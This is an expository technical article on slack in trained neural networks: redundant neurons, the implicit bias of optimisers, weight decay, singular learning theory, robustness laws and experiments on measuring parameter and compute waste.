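# Slack and efficiency in trained neural networks

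## Four meanings of slack in a trained network

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers. Training gradually changes those numbers until the program scores well at some task. Whether training also removes waste is a separate question, and forecasts about how AI systems will behave often assume an answer. This waste is called slack, and it consists of resources a trained system could give up, or reward it could gain, without changing what it is able to do. The word has at least four meanings, and a network can have a lot of slack in one sense and little in another.

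### Networks and training

A network's adjustable numbers are called parameters, and most of them are weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a network as layers of connected processing units, or neurons, with a weight that sets the strength of each connection. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by the weight on that connection, adds the results and one more parameter, its bias, and then passes the sum through a fixed curve called the activation function. One common activation function leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next.

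Most current language models are networks called transformers. They process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token has a long list of numbers that passes through all the layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this list the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream and adds the result of its computation back in, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the token's starting numbers and everything the earlier layers have added. If a layer is removed, the later layers still receive a stream of the right shape, but only experiments can show whether the model still works.

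Training needs a measure of error, the loss. In pre-training, the first and longest stage for a language model, the task is to predict the next token of existing text, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. A probability of 0.5 for the right token costs 0.69; a probability of 0.9 costs 0.11. Gradient descent then works out, for every parameter, how the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly, and takes a small step downhill:

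new value = old value − step size × slope of the loss

Gradient descent is a local search. It uses only the slope of the loss at the network's current parameters, which gives no information about better solutions beyond a region of higher loss. It also stops wherever the slope is zero, so it doesn't move a parameter that could change without affecting the loss.

Reinforcement learning usually comes after pre-training. The model produces outputs, a grader or an automatic test gives each one a score, called the reward, and training makes the high-scoring outputs more likely. *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026) contrasts this use of the model's own outputs with pre-training, which fits a fixed outside dataset. Reinforcement learning also provides much less information for the same computation. Pre-training scores the model on every token, whereas a long task graded only pass or fail at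 the end provides at most one bit. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that demanding tasks provide less than one bit per million generated tokens, roughly a millionth of what pre-training gets from the same computation. The estimate depends on a guess about how long such tasks run, so only its rough size is meaningful.

### The four kinds

Parameter slack is the weights, or digits of weights, that a network can lose with little change in behaviour. Suppose a network that estimates house prices multiplies the floor area by 2,013.4472. Storing 2,013 instead changes the estimate for a 100-square-metre house by about 45, out of some 201,000, so the last four digits are slack.

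Compute slack consists of layers or reasoning steps that run but add little to the result. *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (2024) shows a reasoning model (a language model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers) producing 13 solutions to 2+3. On average, the reasoning models in that comparison used 1,953% more tokens than conventional models to reach the same answer, or about twenty times as many.

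Storage slack is the parameters' unused capacity to hold information. For example, a network that could memorise 1,000 people's birthdays but was trained on only 200 has room for 800 more. Deleting four fifths of its weights could still destroy some of what it memorised, because training may well have spread the 200 birthdays over all of them. A network can therefore have a lot of storage slack but little parameter slack, at least when parameter slack is measured by deleting weights.

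Reward slack is the gap between the reward a model earns in training and the most it could earn with its abilities. If a game-playing model can reach all ten coins in a level but habitually misses two, its reward slack is two coins. It would have no reward slack if those two coins were on a ledge it couldn't reach. Carlsmith (2023), in *On “slack” in training (Section 1.5 of “Scheming AIs”)*, uses “slack” in a similar sense, to mean the room that training leaves for less-than-maximal reward.

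A network can have a surplus of one resource and a shortage of another. Elhage and colleagues note that a single layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the neurons in the earlier layers outnumber the stream's dimensions by a hundred to one, and all of them have to communicate through it. Elhage and colleagues also saw hints that some neurons only clear out the stream's old contents to make space. Such a network might have hundreds of idle neurons and still be very short of room in the stream.

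### Efficient by which cost

A network is efficient if it gets its results with few resources, so calling one efficient requires specifying which resources count. The obvious candidates are the number of weights, the number of bits needed to store each weight, the number of layers, and the number of tokens the model writes before answering. A more abstract one is description length, the length of the shortest message that would let someone else rebuild the network. A network with a million weights, all equal to 0.5, has a very short description length despite its size. Reward also counts, but the network gains reward rather than using it up, so waste here means getting less reward than it could have.

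These measures of efficiency can rank the same networks differently. *The Efficiency Misnomer* (Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues, 2021) compares an ordinary transformer with two variants. The Universal Transformer reuses the same weights at every layer, so it has few parameters but needs a lot of arithmetic for its quality. The Switch Transformer has a great many parameters, in separate blocks, and sends each input through only a few of those blocks. The Universal Transformer ranks above the Switch Transformer on quality per parameter, but below it when quality is compared with arithmetic or speed. Less arithmetic also doesn't always mean a proportional gain in speed. When most of a network's weights are zero, the number of multiplications it needs may fall by orders of magnitude in theory, but Dehghani and colleagues note that the hardware of the time could not deliver a matching gain in speed.

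The 13 solutions to 2 plus 3 were waste only if tokens count against the model. If training rewards only correct answers, a model loses nothing by checking its sum a dozen times. *Efficient Reasoning Models* (Feng, Fang and colleagues, 2025) reviews several methods that add a length penalty to reinforcement learning. One of them, ThinkPrune, rewards a correct answer only if the model reaches it within a token budget, and tightens the budget as training goes on. It cut the tokens used by a small model by a factor of 1.7 to 2.0.

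How much of a model's reasoning is slack also depends on the question. Zhang, Mohananey and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts*, tested models with reasoning switched on and off. On the easiest school arithmetic, the largest model, Qwen3-235B, scored 97.4% in 46.5 words without reasoning and 100% in 320 words with it. On harder word problems, reasoning raised its score from 74.8% to 91.5% and its word count from 118 to 1,022, so not all of the extra reasoning was slack. Zhang and colleagues judge that about 80% of the extra computation on the harder set produced no measurable gain, because their measure of overthinking counts the additional words on questions that the model already gets right without them. This seems a little harsh, since the model can't know beforehand which questions those are, and some of the checking guards against mistakes. Their later proposal is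 better. It says that overthinking starts when the gain from a further step drops below a chosen threshold.

It is harder to tell whether newer models are as wasteful. The 2026 survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* still reports outputs tens or even hundreds of times longer on trivial problems, but cites work from 2024 for that figure.

### Two neurons doing the work of one

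Deleting part of a network and checking whether it still works can be a misleading test of parameter slack, even though this sounds like the easiest kind of slack to measure. A very small network illustrates the problem.

XOR (exclusive or) outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. A network with one hidden neuron (a neuron between the inputs and the output) cannot compute it, but two are enough. *Dissecting a Small Artificial Neural Network* (2025) studies the network with two hidden neurons, which has nine parameters, as one of the smallest that does anything meaningful.

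One can set the nine parameters by hand. Neuron A outputs the sum of the two inputs. Neuron B outputs that sum minus one, or zero if the result is negative. The network's output is A − 2B. If we add a third hidden neuron, C, that is an exact copy of B, and split B's original contribution equally between the two, the output becomes A − B − C.

| Inputs | A | B | C | Full network: A − B − C | C deleted: A − B | C deleted, B doubled: A − 2B |
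|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 (wrong) | 0 |

Deleting C makes the network get one case in four wrong. Changing B's outgoing weight from −1 to −2 then repairs it completely. Training sometimes produces this arrangement in small XOR networks with a spare neuron, where two neurons end up computing the same logical function and sharing the output between them.

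Neuron C is redundant, meaning that a smaller network can compute the same function. It is not removable as it stands, because deleting it without adjusting anything else changes the network's outputs. People easily confuse these two properties. *Investigating Statistical Inference and Covariate Effects in Shallow Neural Networks* (2023) describes a redundant neuron as one that contributes nothing to the prediction, although its test for redundancy also identifies pairs of neurons with matching inputs. C meets that test for redundancy, but it supplies half of a correction the network needs.

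Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*, works with the complete list of ways in which a neuron can be redundant, for networks with one hidden layer and a particular S-shaped activation function. There are four:

- The neuron's outgoing weight is zero.
- Its incoming weight is zero, so that it always outputs the same number.
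- It has the same incoming weight and bias as another neuron.
- Its incoming weight and bias are the exact negatives of another neuron's.

Removing a neuron usually requires an adjustment elsewhere in the network unless its outgoing weight is zero. Removing a constant neuron requires correcting the output's bias. Removing a copy requires adding its outgoing weight to its twin's, as in the XOR repair, and this works for any activation function. For a mirror image, the outgoing weight is subtracted instead. Farrugia-Roberts defines a network's rank as the smallest number of hidden neurons that could compute the same function. The XOR network above has three hidden neurons and rank two.

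The amount of parameter slack measured in this network therefore depends on whether the test allows repairs. Deleting one neuron at a time, and testing after each deletion, will show that no neuron can be removed. If repairs are allowed, a third of the hidden neurons can be removed. Both measurements are correct, so a figure for parameter slack means little without the rule used to measure it.

Training does nothing to remove the duplicate, either. Any pair of outgoing weights for B and C that adds up to −2 gives the same function, such as −1 and −1, −1.5 and −0.5, or −2 and 0. With −2 and 0, C can be removed without changing anything else. But the loss is the same for all these pairs, so gradient descent has no slope to follow towards −2 and 0. Even weight decay, a common training penalty on the sum of squared weights, can be the same for two half-strength copies as for one neuron. Degeneracy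 is the general name for many parameter settings giving the same or nearly the same behaviour. Exact copies are vanishingly rare among all possible settings of the weights, but Farrugia-Roberts suggests that they may matter anyway, because training does not pick settings at random and may favour those that amount to a simpler network.

### Squeezed out or left in

Two expectations about slack follow from all this, and they pull in opposite directions.

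One view is that optimisation removes waste. A neuron that copies another could be computing something else. In a network too small to fit its data well, putting that neuron to use would lower the loss, which is all that gradient descent does, over a very large number of steps. On this view, a trained network should have little waste, and a resource that looks idle probably has a function that nobody has found yet.

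The rival expectation is that training leaves waste wherever nothing penalises it. The loss on XOR is zero with either two or three hidden neurons. An ordinary loss doesn't penalise an extra layer, an unneeded digit or repeated checks of 2 plus 3, so it provides no gradient towards removing them.

The two expectations can both be right in different places, depending on whether the idle resource is scarce, meaning whether the network could lower its loss by using it for something else. In an over-parameterised network, which has more parameters than it needs to fit its training data, many resources are not scarce, and there the two expectations clearly differ. Because training searches locally, waste may survive even where removing it would lower the loss, if every small step away from it raises the loss at first.

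Reward slack can remain even though training optimizes reward directly and should leave little of it. A single pass or fail after a million tokens is a weak training signal, and there is almost no signal when the model already passes nearly every test.

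## What the theory of training predicts

Whether training removes waste depends on what training minimises, and the loss is only part of that. In an over-parameterised network, a vast number of parameter settings reach the same low loss, so the loss alone doesn't determine which one training reaches. The outcome also depends on the path gradient descent takes, on penalties such as weight decay, and on the fact that some functions correspond to far more parameter settings than others. Each of these factors has its own theory, and all the theories concern parameter slack. They give less support than one might expect to the idea that trained networks are lean.

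### The route of gradient descent

Suppose a model fits its data whenever its two weights add up to 2. Infinitely many pairs qualify. If both weights start at zero and the loss is the squared error, the loss has the same slope with respect to each weight at every step, so they rise together and stop at 1 and 1. Gradient descent never reaches 2 and 0, where one weight could be removed. A training method's implicit bias is its tendency to reach some of the equally good solutions rather than others. Here the bias is towards a small sum of squares, which is 2 for weights of 1 and 1 but 4 for weights of 2 and 0. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) points out that the same holds for any linear model that has more weights than it needs and starts from zero under this loss.

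Their own theorem is about classification. A linear classifier multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results to get a score, and picks one class if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. Suppose that the data are separable, meaning that some choice of weights classifies every training example correctly. The usual loss for this task never quite reaches zero, and scaling up a correct classifier always lowers it, so gradient descent makes the weights grow for ever. Only their direction settles down, that is, their proportions to one another. Soudry and colleagues proved that this direction converges to the maximum-margin solution, which solves the following problem:

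minimise w₁² + w₂² + …, subject to a score of at least 1 on the correct side for every training example

So gradient descent heads for the classifier with the smallest sum of squared weights, although nobody put that sum into the loss.

This happens because the loss falls exponentially as the score improves. An example with a score of 5 contributes a gradient about 150 times as large as an example with a score of 10. Doubling all the weights raises that ratio to about 22,000. Eventually almost all of the gradient comes from the few examples closest to the boundary, and each step moves the boundary away from them.

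Training approaches the maximum-margin direction very slowly. The loss falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of steps, but the distance to that direction typically falls only as 1/log t. Halving the distance requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million.

Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extended the result to many deep networks. A network is homogeneous if multiplying all its parameters by c multiplies its output by c^L for some fixed L. Networks with the ReLU activation function, which turns negative sums into zero, have this property if they have no biases, and L is then the number of layers. For example, doubling every weight in such a network with three layers multiplies its output by eight. Once a homogeneous network classifies its whole training set correctly, a smoothed version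 of its margin never decreases, and its weights approach a direction that satisfies the first-order conditions for the smallest sum of squares. These conditions hold at the best solution but can also hold at a much worse one, just as the ground is level at the bottom of a small dip as well as at the bottom of the valley.

Real language models violate several assumptions of the maximum-margin theorems. Their layers add to a residual stream, which makes them non-homogeneous. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (Cai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) extends part of the theory to networks with residual connections, but its proof requires the training loss to have already fallen below a stricter threshold, which depends on how far the network departs from homogeneity. The lack of separability is a bigger problem. Different documents continue differently after "She was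 born in", so no model can rank the right token first every time. The theorems describe what happens long after a perfect fit, which pre-training on ordinary text doesn't reach.

### Weight decay and duplicate neurons

Weight decay explicitly adds the sum of squared weights to the loss. Lyu and Li note that earlier work had shown that a weight-decay penalty also leads homogeneous networks to the maximum-margin direction as its strength goes to zero. The question for parameter slack is therefore much the same with or without weight decay, namely whether a small sum of squares means few neurons.

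Splitting a ReLU neuron into two identical ones need not increase the weight penalty. A neuron with an input weight of 2 and an output weight of 2 contributes 4x to the output for a positive input x. Its penalty, taken as half the sum of squared weights, is (4 + 4)/2 = 4. Two identical neurons with all four weights set to the square root of 2 contribute 2x each, so together they compute the same function, and their total penalty is also (2 + 2 + 2 + 2)/2 = 4.

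The same tie occurs with other numbers. A ReLU neuron that multiplies its input by c has the smallest penalty, exactly c, when both its weights are √c. The total penalty is then the sum of the neurons' multipliers, however many neurons there are. Splitting 4x unevenly into 3x and x, for example, also gives a penalty of 4.

Weight decay does remove some other kinds of waste. It shrinks the weights of a neuron that contributes nothing. It also removes neurons that cancel each other: if one neuron contributes 5x and a copy contributes −x, the pair has a penalty of 6, while a single neuron contributing 4x has a penalty of 4. Weight decay also discourages copies of longer chains. A chain of two hidden neurons with three weights of 2 multiplies its input by 8 and has a penalty of 6. Two parallel chains that multiply by 4 each, with weights of about 1.59, have a total penalty of about 7.6. (A preference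 for circuits that produce the same output from smaller weights is also central to one explanation of grokking, the late switch of some small networks from memorising to a general rule.) But the penalty makes no difference to side-by-side copies of a single neuron, the most common textbook case of redundancy.

There is also no loss barrier between the duplicated version and the leaner one. Farrugia-Roberts proved, for the one-hidden-layer networks he studied, that if a network has a redundant neuron, all the parameter settings that compute its function form one connected set. A path of straight segments leads from the duplicated version to a version with a blank neuron that can be deleted. The function stays the same along this path, so the loss is constant, as in the XOR example. If at least half of the neurons are surplus, seven segments are always enough.

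The measure of weight size depends on the training method, and the sum of squares applies to plain gradient descent. Developers of large language models mostly use other optimisers, meaning other rules for turning slopes into steps. Adam divides each weight's step by the recent size of its slope, so that all weights move at a similar pace. Muon does something comparable for whole matrices of weights. In *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, Gronich and Vardi (2026) proved that these optimisers also tend towards maximum margins, but with different measures of the size of the weights. Adam's measure is the largest single weight, and Muon's is the largest spectral norm of any layer's weight matrix. The spectral norm is the most that a matrix can stretch an input. The measures for the two small networks above are as follows.

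| Measure of size | One neuron, both weights 2 | Two neurons, all weights √2 |
|---|---|---|
| Half the sum of squares (gradient descent) | 4 | 4 |
| Largest single weight (Adam) | 2 | 1.41 |
| Largest spectral norm (Muon) | 2 | 2 |
| Number of weights | 2 | 4 |

The duplicated network is better by Adam's measure, and a hundred copies would be better still, with no weight above 0.2. Adam's implicit bias therefore favours spreading a job over many neurons, at least where these weights are the largest in the network. AdamW, the usual form of weight decay for Adam, also favours this. Gronich and Vardi cite a 2024 proof by Xie and Li that, if AdamW converges, it ends at a candidate for the lowest loss under a cap on the largest weight. With a cap of 1.5, one neuron can multiply its input by at most 2.25, so multiplying by 4 takes two neurons.

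This supports only a cautious conclusion. Gronich and Vardi cover only two-class problems and smooth activation functions, which excludes the plain ReLU. They also assume that the network fits all its training examples and that the direction of its weights converges. Still, none of the measures that these theorems link to real optimisers is the number of weights. Soudry and colleagues mention a method that favours a small sum of absolute weights, which tends to make more weights zero, but it changes one weight at a time, and nobody trains large networks that way.

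### How many settings compute the same function

Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed, starts from degeneracy. It measures how much of the parameter space around a solution performs almost as well as the solution itself. Let ε be the excess loss that one is willing to accept. As ε becomes small, the volume of acceptable settings follows the law

volume ≈ c · ε^λ · (−log ε)^(m−1)

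where c is a constant, λ is the learning coefficient and m, a whole number called the multiplicity, makes a smaller correction. A low λ means that the volume shrinks slowly as the standard gets stricter, because many settings behave alike.

Two parameters, x and y, are enough to show the differences. Both range from −1 to 1, so the square of possible settings has an area of 4. If the excess loss is x² + y², both parameters have to be close to zero, and the acceptable settings form a small disc. If it is x², the value of y is irrelevant, and they form a strip. If it is x²y², either parameter can take any value as long as the other is zero. This happens with a neuron that ought to contribute nothing, where x is its incoming weight and y is its outgoing weight. The neuron contributes nothing if either weight is zero.

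| Excess loss | λ | m | Acceptable area at ε = 0.0001 | At ε = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x² + y² | 1 | 1 | 0.0003 | 0.000003 |
| x² | 1/2 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.004 |
| x²y² | 1/2 | 2 | 0.22 | 0.03 |

At the looser standard, the third kind of solution takes up about 700 times as much room as the first. Making the standard 100 times stricter shrinks the disc by a factor of 100 but the cross-shaped region by a factor of only about 7.

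Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, connect this volume to description length. Imagine a sender who has to transmit n data points to a receiver, where both know the network's architecture but only the sender knows the trained weights. The sender first transmits the weights to some precision and then the data, in a code based on the network's predictions. More precise weights make the first part longer and the second part shorter. The best compromise is to specify the weights well enough that the excess loss is around 1/n. If the acceptable settings fill a large part of the parameter space, a rough description is enough to hit them. Urdshals and colleagues prove that a code exists whose extra length, compared with a code based on the true distribution of the data, is

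λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + O(1)

where O(1) stands for an amount that stays bounded as n grows. For a million data points, and leaving out that bounded amount, the two parameters in the table would cost about 20 bits in the first case, 10 in the second and 6 in the third.

In classical statistics, where every parameter has its own detectable effect, λ is always half the number of parameters. In a neural network it can be much lower. The theory calls a function simple, relative to an architecture, if it takes up a lot of parameter space. In a fixed architecture, a simpler function leaves more of the parameters, or more of their digits, free to vary. If training favours simple functions, that bias can therefore increase parameter slack. People who expect it to produce a network with little slack are confusing the simplicity of the function with the efficiency of the network that computes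 it.

A weight that is free to vary can't always be deleted. In the earlier XOR network, only the sum of the two copies' outgoing weights matters, so these weights form the same kind of strip as in the table, with the same λ. But the strip runs diagonally, so setting one weight to zero without adjusting the other moves the network off the strip.

The theory also doesn't show that training favors low values of λ. Its firm results concern Bayesian learning, which weighs all parameter settings by how well they explain the data. With n data points, it favors the solution with the lowest total of n times the loss plus λ log n, approximately. Suppose one solution has a λ of 10 and another has a λ of 100 but a loss lower by 0.01. Bayesian learning favors the first up to about 104,000 data points and the second after that. With enough data the loss always dominates, so λ decides only between solutions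 of nearly equal loss. Urdshals and colleagues report similar shifts from simpler to more accurate solutions in networks trained by gradient descent, but the evidence there is only experimental.

### The test on Pythia

Urdshals and colleagues tested the link between λ and compression on Pythia, a family of language models whose developers saved copies at many points in training. They used models with between 14 million and 6.9 billion parameters and compressed them mainly by quantisation, which stores each weight in fewer bits. For each saved copy, they rounded every weight to one of a limited number of evenly spaced levels, chose the range of levels that did the least damage, and looked for the smallest number of levels that raised the loss by no more than 0.5. They estimated λ separately, by making random changes to the weights around their trained values and measuring the average rise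 in loss.

The copies with a higher estimated λ needed more levels. Over a large part of training, the relation was close to linear, and a straight line accounted for at least 98% of the variation in each model. Both quantities mostly rose during training, so the models' weights came to need more precision and, by this measure, had less slack.

That is decent evidence that the estimates track something real about compressibility. It is weaker evidence for the theory, for several reasons.

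- Two quantities that both rise during training will correlate whatever the connection between them. Urdshals and colleagues themselves note that the number of levels looks much the same when they plot it against the training step instead of λ.
- The straight lines leave out some of the saved copies, and the study leaves out everything after step 90,000, because the original training runs seemed unstable there.
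- The theory predicts a straight line for the number of bits, which is the logarithm of the number of levels. The graphs show a straight line for the number of levels itself. Going from 16 levels to 32 takes one more bit, and so does going from 32 to 64, so the two can't both be straight over a wide range.
- A rise of 0.5 in the loss is large. It means that the probability of the right token falls by about 39% in a typical case. Other thresholds gave similar curves, but this is a generous notion of "little change in behaviour".

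The estimates of λ are also far too low to take literally. They are in the hundreds for models with millions or billions of parameters, and they depend on the settings of the estimation procedure. In this experiment the estimate was 30 times the average rise in loss, so a value of 100 corresponds to a rise of about 3.3. A model perturbed that much no longer works, whereas the law of volumes concerns very small values of ε.

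The step from volume to rounding is also loose, as the strip in the table shows. Urdshals and colleagues assume, in what they call a less formal argument, that rounding is safe if a grid cell has no more volume than the acceptable region. The strip has an area of 0.04, which would allow square cells 0.2 wide. But rounding x by up to 0.1 can produce an excess loss of 0.01, a hundred times the tolerance. The wide range of acceptable y values doesn't make up for the narrow range of x unless the compression method gives the two parameters different precision.

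Other ways of compressing the models gave less clear results. Replacing weight matrices with products of smaller ones mostly followed the expected pattern, although the largest model levelled off late in training. Urdshals and colleagues also removed attention heads (the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens) at random and retrained briefly, but the results were too irregular for them to attempt the comparison. A single measure of degeneracy seems to predict slack in the precision of weights better than slack in whole components.

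The theorem behind these predictions assumes that some setting of the network's parameters reproduces the true distribution of the data exactly, and that data points are independent of one another. Tokens in a text are not independent, but one can treat whole chunks of text as the data points, which Urdshals and colleagues consider reasonable for pre-training. They say their framework doesn't yet explain what fine-tuning and reinforcement learning add.

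### A use for surplus parameters

So far, surplus has meant parameters beyond what the network needs to fit its data. This may be the wrong yardstick. To pass a curve through n points one needs about n adjustable numbers, but Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that a smooth curve can require many more. They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, the most that the output can change per unit of change in the input. A network with a high constant may change its answer completely when someone alters an image too slightly for a person to notice. For n data points with d dimensions each and a network with p parameters, their result is that

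Lipschitz constant ≥ roughly √(n·d / p)

If a model has as many parameters as data points, the constant is at least about √d. Lowering this bound to 1 takes about n·d parameters, which is d times as many as fitting the data alone requires.

The proof uses a property of high-dimensional space called isoperimetry, by which a smooth function takes nearly the same value on nearly all inputs. Such a function is therefore very unlikely to fit partly random labels. For a function with Lipschitz constant L, the probability is at most about e^(−nd/L²). A network with p parameters can produce roughly e^p noticeably different functions, so for one of them to fit the labels, p must be at least about nd/L². Rearranging this gives the formula.

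Bubeck and Sellke apply the law to MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 small images of handwritten digits, but call this highly speculative. Each image has 784 pixels, but the images vary in far fewer independent ways, so Bubeck and Sellke guess that the data has 15 to 150 effective dimensions. The law then requires between one and ten million parameters. In earlier experiments by other researchers, accuracy under small, deliberate distortions jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about three million. The law's estimate matches these results roughly, but much better than the classical rule's prediction of tens of thousands of parameters.

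The law also covers compressed networks, so it applies to parameter slack. If most of the weights are zero, the number of non-zero weights essentially takes the place of p. Distillation, which trains a small network to imitate a large one, improves the trade-off by no more than a logarithmic factor. Weights that can be deleted without changing a network's accuracy may therefore have been keeping the function smooth, so they may not be slack when the network is tested on distorted inputs, even if half of the weights can be removed this way.

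The law is a lower limit, however. Small networks can't be smooth under its conditions, but training won't necessarily use extra parameters for smoothness. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops the assumption about high-dimensional space and obtains only √(n/p), in which case a number of parameters proportional to n may be enough. The choice of loss seems to matter less, since *Does Order Matter* (2026) lists an extension from squared error to common classification losses. Bubeck and Sellke also mention another definition of smoothness, for networks with one hidden layer, under which the trade-off disappears.

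For language models, the law's most doubtful condition is that the network fits its training data more closely than the noise should allow, which amounts to memorising random details. Bubeck and Sellke note that stopping training at the noise level could avoid the law's conclusion. The law would then set no minimum size for a model that predicts the next token only as well as the text permits, though it might still apply to passages the model has memorised.

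### What the loss leaves out

None of these quantities contains a term for computation. The pre-training loss depends only on the model's probabilities, so a 12-layer model and a 50-layer model with the same probabilities have the same loss. In an ordinary transformer, the developers fix the number of layers before training, and every token passes through all of them. If the prediction has effectively stopped changing by layer 30, the remaining layers still run, and the loss does not penalize the extra computation.

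Weight decay can shrink the weights of a useless layer towards zero, so that the layer adds almost nothing to the residual stream. This doesn't reduce the computation needed to run the layer, because the hardware still carries out the same multiplications with smaller numbers.

Description length leaves out running time as well. A network that reuses one set of weights at every layer, as the Universal Transformer does, has a short description but saves no arithmetic. (The argument that pressure for short programs favours inner search, a learned procedure that compares candidate plans before choosing one, depends on this difference, because a search procedure can be brief to write down and slow to run.)

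The only remaining pressure is indirect and comes from limited depth. A model with too few layers should have little compute slack, but where extra depth no longer improves the predictions much, the standard loss does not reward the model for finishing its computation in fewer layers.

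## Small networks whose smallest solution is known

Measuring parameter slack directly requires comparing the size of the trained network with the size of the smallest network that does the same job. Nobody knows that smallest size for a language model, but for a few small tasks researchers either know it or have a solution small enough to compare against, so they can check whether training ends up near it.

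### Tasks with a known solution

Papailiopoulos maintains a public ranking of the smallest transformers that can add two ten-digit numbers, with separate categories for trained networks and networks with hand-set weights. The first two trained networks, which came from AI coding tools, had 6,080 and 1,644 parameters, and later entries had far fewer. A hand-made adder called *TinyAdder* has nine, although its author admits that this stretches the rules for counting parameters. A hand-made network proves that a solution of its size exists, but not that gradient descent could find it.

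Training may even move a network away from such a solution when it starts there. *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (Lan, Chemla and Katzir, 2024) examines a simple formal language for which theory supplies a correct network. A formal language is a set of strings that follow an exact rule, such as any number of a's followed by the same number of b's. The paper shows that the correct network is not an optimum of the usual training objectives, even with penalties on the size of the weights, so a better search for the optimum would not find it. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (Abudy, Well and colleagues, 2025) reports that ordinary training starting from perfect networks pushed the weights away from them. This is probably because any finite set of examples has accidental patterns, and a network that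 fits them gets a lower loss than one that follows the rule exactly. In both studies, the correct network became the best solution once the objective included the network's description length.

Teacher-student experiments give the most control. Researchers fix a small network with random weights, the teacher, and train a second network, the student, to reproduce its outputs. If both have the same architecture, a student as wide as its teacher can fit the data perfectly, so any further neurons are surplus. *On the Impact of Overparameterization* (2023) proves that a student wider than its teacher recovers it exactly in an idealised case with unlimited data and neurons that square their inputs. The surplus neurons need not vanish. In an example from *Expand-and-Cluster* (2023), a 12-neuron student matches a 4-neuron teacher almost perfectly, with several student neurons jointly reproducing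 one teacher neuron. One step in recovering the teacher is to merge duplicate neurons and add up their outgoing weights, which also worked on the XOR network.

### Counting directions instead of weights

Deleting weights one at a time can miss this kind of shared work. *Functional Degeneracy in Neural Networks* (Matveev, Esser and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts directions in parameter space. A direction sets the proportions in which all the parameters change together, for instance raising one weight by 2 whenever another falls by 1. The paper's measure, the behavioural recovery rank, takes five steps to compute.

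1. Run the trained network on a set of probe inputs and record its outputs. The main experiments use the training inputs.
2. Define the behavioural loss of any altered version of the network as half the average squared difference between its outputs and the recorded ones. The correct answers play no part in this.
3. Close to the trained weights, the behavioural loss has the shape of a bowl that is steep in some directions and nearly flat in others. Find these directions (the eigenvectors of the matrix of second derivatives, or Hessian) and rank them from steepest to flattest.
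4. Go back to a reference point, such as all parameters at zero, and restore the trained values only along the k steepest directions.
5. The behavioural recovery rank is the smallest k at which the restored network performs as well as a chosen tolerance demands.

A model that multiplies its input by the sum of two weights might end training with weights of 1.5 and 0.5. Raising both weights together changes the output, while raising one and lowering the other by the same amount does not. Restoring only the first direction gives weights of 1 and 1, which still add up to 2, so the recovery rank is 1. Deleting the smaller weight leaves a sum of 1.5 instead of 2, so pruning has to keep both.

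In the main experiment, the teacher had ten inputs, ten hidden neurons and ten outputs. Students had between 3 and 20 hidden neurons and trained on 2,048 examples without weight decay. Matveev and colleagues repeated the experiment with five different teachers. Each additional hidden neuron adds 21 parameters (ten incoming weights, a bias and ten outgoing weights). Up to the teacher's width, each one raised the recovery rank by 10.8 directions, about half the number of parameters it added. Beyond that width, each one raised it by 1.7, or 8% of the parameters added. When the researchers fitted the position of this change without assuming where it would be, they got 9.5 hidden neurons, with a 90% interval from 8.6 to 11.3.

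Matveev and colleagues pruned the students in one shot, meaning without retraining. They deleted the smallest weights, or whole neurons, or the weights whose removal should do the least harm according to the curvature of the behavioural loss. With all three methods, the number of parameters that had to be kept continued to grow as the students became wider than the teacher. Judged by pruning, the wider students seem to need their extra neurons, but the recovery rank shows that they mostly do not.

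Two of the follow-up experiments qualify this contrast. In the first, Matveev and colleagues recalculated the best output weights after each deletion, which is a general form of the XOR repair. The number of parameters that neuron pruning kept then stopped growing with the student's width and came close to the number it kept when applied to the teacher. Much of the slack could therefore be removed one neuron at a time, provided that the remaining neurons could compensate. When individual weights were deleted instead, the number kept still grew with width, even with the repair. In the second experiment, they tightened the tolerance, requiring the restored network to recover 98% of the improvement over a network with all its parameters at zero. The rank then kept growing with width. The extra neurons in a wide student have small effects on the output, so whether they count as slack depends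 on how closely the copy must match the original.

Matveev and colleagues also tracked the rank during training. For students at least as wide as the teacher, the rank rose by at most 25 directions after the first quarter of training, while the test error fell by a factor of between 10 and 1,000. If training removed unneeded directions after fitting the data, the rank should have dropped noticeably in this period. But these runs lasted only 4,000 steps and had no weight decay, so they don't rule out slower removal.

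### The same measure on handwritten digits

Matveev and colleagues also trained networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. These networks had two hidden layers of 32 to 160 neurons each, or about 26,500 to 153,000 parameters. The recovery rank kept rising with width instead of flattening. It grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, although it remained a small fraction of that number. They interpret this to mean that the networks are still limited by their capacity, in the sense that extra width adds directions that matter to the behaviour.

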